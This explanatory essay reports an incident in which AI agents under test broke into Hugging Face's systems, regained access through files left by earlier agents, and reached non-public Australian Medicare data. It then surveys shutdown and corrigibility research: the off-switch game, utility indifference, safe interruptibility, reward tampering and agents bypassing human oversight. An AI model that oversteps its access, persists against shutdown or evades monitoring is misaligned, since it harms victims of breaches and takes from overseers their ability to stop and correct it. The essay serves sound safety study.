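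Finding every copy took longest. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models chiefly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which was handling little traffic. Staff can easily miss a copy like that if they look for unusual levels of activity, so it would be better to check which computers hold the model's files.

On 19 July, agents built on a different model regained administrator access to an internal service by using files that earlier agents had left behind. Ending a program does not erase what it has stored elsewhere, so responders also have to look for anything that would let another agent resume its work.

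OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This changes the default that applied on 27 June, when the test continued unless somebody chose to stop it. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests across the company, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert.

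If the alert had come only when the attack began, the two half-hours together would have been too long to prevent the first theft. Agents obtained their first credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems within half an hour of breaking in, early on 11 July. But they did not run their own commands on its servers until about eleven hours later, so a pause after an hour could have prevented most of the damage.

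OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection using what it learned from this incident, so a different kind of attack would be a harder test. Even then, the alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the agents.

### The Medicare portal

In another case, OpenAI learned what one of its agents had done too late to stop it. On 18 June, the agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing past training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the agent had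 not accessed personal health records.

Officials could still have checked the portal for damage and fixed the weakness, but only after someone told them about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he promised the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident.

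Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in a way they should not. He said this allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it measures only how quickly OpenAI told a victim. An agent can do a lot in two days, given that Knight's router did its damage in 45 minutes.

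### Pausing everything

Management can also stop a whole category of work without first identifying the faulty agent. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

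These pauses were broad overrides. They needed less diagnosis than a repair and gave staff time to strengthen security and test the new controls. Because the pauses also delayed useful research, OpenAI continued some smaller training runs and tests, which it needed to find out whether its models were safe enough for the paused work to resume.

Which models a pause covers matters as much as the size of the pause. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, so a pause on models intended for release would not have covered it. OpenAI had stopped training and using that model in a separate step on 25 July.

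Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The pause's scope depended less on what OpenAI planned to do with a model than on what the model could do, which is a better guide to the harm it might cause. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That leaves the decision to OpenAI, which restarted its tests on 7 July, so it would help to have someone outside the company check the safeguards first.

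## Why a machine would accept being switched off

Knight's staff had no quick way to stop its router, but the router did nothing to prevent a stop. A program that plans its own actions may favour one that avoids a stop if stopping would leave its goal unmet. Researchers study this problem mostly with mathematical models of very simple machines.

### How a goal can count against the button

In these models, an agent is a machine that gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the park mower scores one point for each strip it cuts. It has 100 strips left, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the keeper will stop it before it starts. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected score is 0.8 × 100, or 80. If it first drives behind the trees, where the radio doesn't reach, it cuts two fewer strips but nobody can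 stop it. Its score is then 98, so it takes the detour.

Nobody programmed this mower to preserve itself, but its scoring rule counts only grass, and a stopped mower cuts none. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the remark "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, also cites the opposite view, that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone builds in an instinct for self-preservation. The mower is a counterexample, but only because it takes the button into account when planning and has a way to avoid it.

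Most machines lack one or both. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when a machine can consider disabling its shutdown code, misleading its programmers or building other machines that have no button. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), tested language models and found that unfinished tasks lead some of the most advanced ones to resist shutdown.

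### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They set four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a stop button, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

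They then concentrated on shutdown, as a small problem that mathematicians could state exactly. They wanted a utility function with these effects:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
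5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The third condition matters because an agent whose goal is to stop can be dangerous. If it can't reach its own button, the quickest way to get someone to press it may be to do something alarming.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that condition, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It covers any request to shut down, with or without a button, but applies only in specified circumstances. This limit is sensible, because obeying every order to stop could be fatal in an aircraft, but somebody has to specify the circumstances correctly.

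Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for ways to avoid shutdown. They reject deducting points for deceiving people or blocking the button because the agent would still gain from avoiding shutdown, so it would search for a method that the definition of "deceiving" or "blocking" fails to cover.

### Making the machine indifferent

The mower's designer could award it c points for stopping. Its expected score is then 80 + 0.2c if it leaves the button alone, and still 98 if it hides behind the trees, so hiding is better when c is below 90. But when c is above 100, the mower does best by driving at the flower beds until the keeper stops it.

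A value between 90 and 100 avoids both problems, but the range narrows as the mower loses fewer points by hiding. If it lost none, only exactly 100 would work. The right value also changes as the mower works. If the remaining grass turns out to be worth 120 points and c is still 100, hiding is worth 118 points, compared with 116 for leaving the button alone.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which recalculates the award for every action. Let N be the agent's ordinary score and S its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives N. If somebody does, it receives S plus a correction for the action a that it took earlier:

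f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

where E means the expected value. The correction makes the expected score E[N | no press, a] in both cases. For the original mower, that is 100 if it leaves the button alone and 98 if it hides, whatever the chance of a press. Hiding now costs two points and gains nothing. Once the keeper presses the button, the correction is fixed, so the mower can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

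Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when told to, and that it won't give up even a little utility just to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. They also found two serious faults in the design.

The agent has no reason to make the things it builds obey the button. Suppose it writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Adding a shutdown function takes a little extra work, which lowers N slightly. Leaving the function out lowers S a lot, but the correction rises by exactly the same amount, so the agent leaves it out, however little work this saves and however dangerous the machinery is.

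The corrected agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can make it seek a press after bad news. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected score given no press is 10, and the correction gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do damage after every bad result so that people would shut it down.

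Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this second fault. They were less hopeful about the building site, because the compensation that causes the problem is also what makes the agent indifferent. They also left open what shutting down should involve for an agent halfway through a building, since immediately letting go of a crane's controls could injure people nearby.

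### Robots that learn from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid its operator without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Ignoring the time the robot takes to go outside, these interruptions reduce the average reward for an outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers considered the outdoor work more important.

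"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learner as safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually behaves as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. An interruption temporarily replaces the learner's chosen action with another, such as standing still. Whether this distorts what the learner learns depends on how it updates its estimates.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods. Both keep a table with an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

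Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the next actions available)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the next action the robot actually takes)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to take a poor action, Sarsa includes that action in its target. Q-learning's target uses the best available action, whether or not the robot was allowed to take it.

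Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with a discount factor γ of 0.5. A robot can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5), or 1.8. It can earn 1 per step by moving to a place where a person may force it to take an action that earns nothing. The move is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if the chance of interruption is at least one half. A robot using Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. A robot using Q-learning still estimates the move's value as 2, so it moves there.

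A simple change fixes Sarsa. When a person interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This result is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

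The guarantees require the robot to keep exploring, so the proofs allow it to ignore some presses of the button early on. On one schedule used in the proofs, the chance that a press has no effect after t steps is c/log t. With c set to 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c would make failures rarer but slow the exploration. That failure rate might be acceptable in a warehouse, but not for a mower beside a pond.

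The method also assumes that the reward is correct and that the robot has nothing to learn from being interrupted. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a Q-learner behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, and so ignores the possibility that people will change its behaviour. The warehouse robot will therefore keep going out in the rain, however many times someone has to fetch it. Safe interruptibility is also unsuitable for a shutdown at two o'clock every morning, because a good robot would prepare for that by finishing or setting down its load.

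### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the opposite approach, in which the machine learns something useful from being stopped. Their game has a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much a proposed action is worth to her. Only she knows this value, U, which may be negative.

The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. A switched-off robot is worth 0. Without asking, the robot can do no better than

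max(E[U], 0)

because it has to choose between acting and stopping using only its average estimate. If it asks, a perfectly informed and rational person lets it act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0, so

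E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and the robot never loses by asking. It strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If U is +10 | If U is −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

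All of the improvement from 2 to 6 comes from the cases in which she stops the robot. If lightning instead disabled the robot 40 per cent of the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch only because the person using it knows something about U.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

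0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth more than acting at once, which has a value of 2, only while the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that favours acting should ask only if the person makes fewer mistakes than it does. A robot that is 99 per cent sure it should act should therefore ignore anyone who errs more than once in a hundred answers.

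Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how erratic she is. With β at 5, she wrongly stops an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth +1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is

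σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which permission becomes more likely as U rises, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss if she overruled the robot at random. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and her answers depend strongly on U.

They give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, who showed that a machine with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. Every case of this kind depends on the machine having judged both itself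 and the person correctly.

Greater uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to ask, but it also makes the robot worse at picking useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

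### When the answer may not arrive

The off-switch game assumes a perfect connection. As an illustration, the arithmetic here extends the game to an unreliable one. This extension does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot consults a perfectly informed person, whose reply arrives with probability q. If the reply doesn't arrive, the robot follows a default. Designers of fallback behaviour also have to choose that default.

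With the same 60 per cent chance of +10, a reply is worth 6 on average. When the robot hears nothing, acting is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0. The two defaults are then worth

Act on silence: 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q

Stop on silence: 6q

Acting is the better default whenever q is below 1. If the odds are reversed, so that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6, its expected value is −2 and a reply is worth only 4. Acting on silence is then worth 4q − 2(1 − q), or 6q − 2, and stopping on silence is worth 4q.

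| Chance that the reply arrives | Good on average: act on silence | Good on average: stop on silence | Harmful on average: act on silence | Harmful on average: stop on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

If the robot gets no answer, the better default is to act when the action's average value is positive and to stop when it is negative. The results in every column improve as the connection does, so this robot has a reason to keep its radio working, unlike the mower that drove behind the trees. But the wrong default can remove its reason to ask. If the action is good on average and the designer makes the robot stop after silence, asking is worth less than acting at once when q is below one third.

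The calculation treats silence as pure chance. If the fault that makes an action dangerous also tends to cut the connection, silence is evidence that the action is bad. Suppose replies arrive 95 per cent of the time when the action is good but only 50 per cent of the time when it is bad. If the robot hears nothing, the chance that the action is good falls from the original 60 per cent to about 13 per cent, so it should stop.

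### Wrong beliefs about the goal

A robot in the off-switch game defers because its beliefs make the person's answer valuable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in those beliefs. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game, in which a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

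In his example, the machine chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose value depends on a fact about the person. The two possible versions of that fact are equally likely. The machine has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error that turns a minus sign into a plus.

| | Safe action | Risky action, favourable fact | Risky action, unfavourable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value to the person | 1 | 2 | −50 |
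| Score in the faulty machine | 1 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine scores the risky action higher in both cases, so nothing the person tells it about the fact can change its choice. It ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. As a result, she loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. She gains at most 1.9 on average from the other cases, so she loses overall whatever instructions she gives.

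Carey then changed the machine so that it always obeys a stop command, whatever its beliefs. The person can now ask for the safe action and stop the machine if it takes the risky path. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The fix holds only if the machine has to pass through a point where the button works, because a faulty machine will take any way round it. Adding a large score for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down, so she gets nothing. A simple form of utility indifference helps if going round the button lowers the machine's score, but not if it raises the score even slightly.

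In the off-switch game, the machine uses the same beliefs to choose an action and to decide whether to accept a stop, so one error can make both fail. Engineers try to remove this weakness from an emergency stop by separating it from the normal controls. Carey would prefer a shutdown that depends on one small, checked piece of software, since the button is meant to work when everything else has gone wrong.

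A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave, argues that every method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, but accepts that some are more fragile than others. This is a fair defence of continued research, but it doesn't answer Carey's comparison, in which much less of the machine had to be correct for it to obey a stop command than to learn the person's values.

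Two further assumptions matter even if the beliefs are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Asking must also carry no penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed this condition to be necessary. When the robot was 60 per cent sure, asking gained it 4 points, enough to outweigh a small penalty. At 99 per cent, acting at once is worth 9.8 points and asking is worth 9.9, so a delay that lost more than 0.1 points would remove the reason to ask.

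### Private information

Garber and colleagues keep the assumptions that the person is rational, that she and the machine share the same aims, and that asking her questions carries no penalty, but they let the two know different things. In their main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The person knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

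| Person's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth (−1 + 5)/4, or 1, on average. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person still gives the same answers, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, although she is rational and both want the same outcome.

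The problem disappears if the person knows everything the assistant knows, because the assistant can then always defer to her without loss, even if neither of them knows all the facts. It also disappears if the assistant knows everything she knows, because it then never needs to ask. An assistant that could tell her which code it had would also lose nothing by always deferring, and the files would then be worth 2 on average, more than under either arrangement above.

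Partly improving the person's information, or her communication with the assistant, can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the person at first sees only whether hers begins with 1 or 2, and the best assistant always asks. When she can see the full version number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Garber and colleagues constructed games with limited communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

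In these examples the person usually benefits when the assistant bypasses her, so bypassing her isn't obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case the assistant is avoiding oversight to pursue an incomplete goal. They also found that giving her more information can lower the payoff if she ignores what the assistant's question reveals, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

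Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist but leave open how common they are. Their game also lasts for only one decision. Still, a machine that works faster than its supervisor and has more sensors will usually know things she doesn't, so the original game's assumption that she knows everything relevant is hard to defend.

Other researchers have revised how the game represents information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in the standard form for games in which players lack some of the facts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the robot in that version doesn't learn what the person prefers. The 2025 paper instead treats the person's choice as a message from someone with private knowledge, which is closer to the original idea that the machine should learn something from being stopped.

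### Limits on a single reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of decision problems. The class includes problems in which the agent can either shut down and receive no further reward, or tamper with its reward so that it receives a fixed amount that is more than twice the largest ordinary reward.

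Suppose ordinary rewards never exceed 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Working without tampering is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Tampering gives a reward above 2 at every later step, which is worth more than 18 in total, and shutting down is worth 0. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards will therefore tamper. The theorem rules out a reward that a designer could use everywhere, but not one that works for a particular machine with no way to tamper.

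The paper's remedy is to keep safety and performance as separate scores and always give safety priority. This avoids the weighing that let the agent on the building site give up an enormous amount of safety for a small saving. The designer still has to define the safety score correctly, so Carey's objection still applies, but only to part of the machine. The paper also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after someone has hacked it, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

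*The Veto Variable* narrows the original worry. It accepts that a machine has less reason to resist a human stop if the stop can teach it something or correct it, but claims that the incentive to avoid override remains for a machine that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. The paper presents this claim as a conjecture, and whether it holds depends on how well behaviour selected in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. A designer could test that by issuing stop commands under conditions absent from training.
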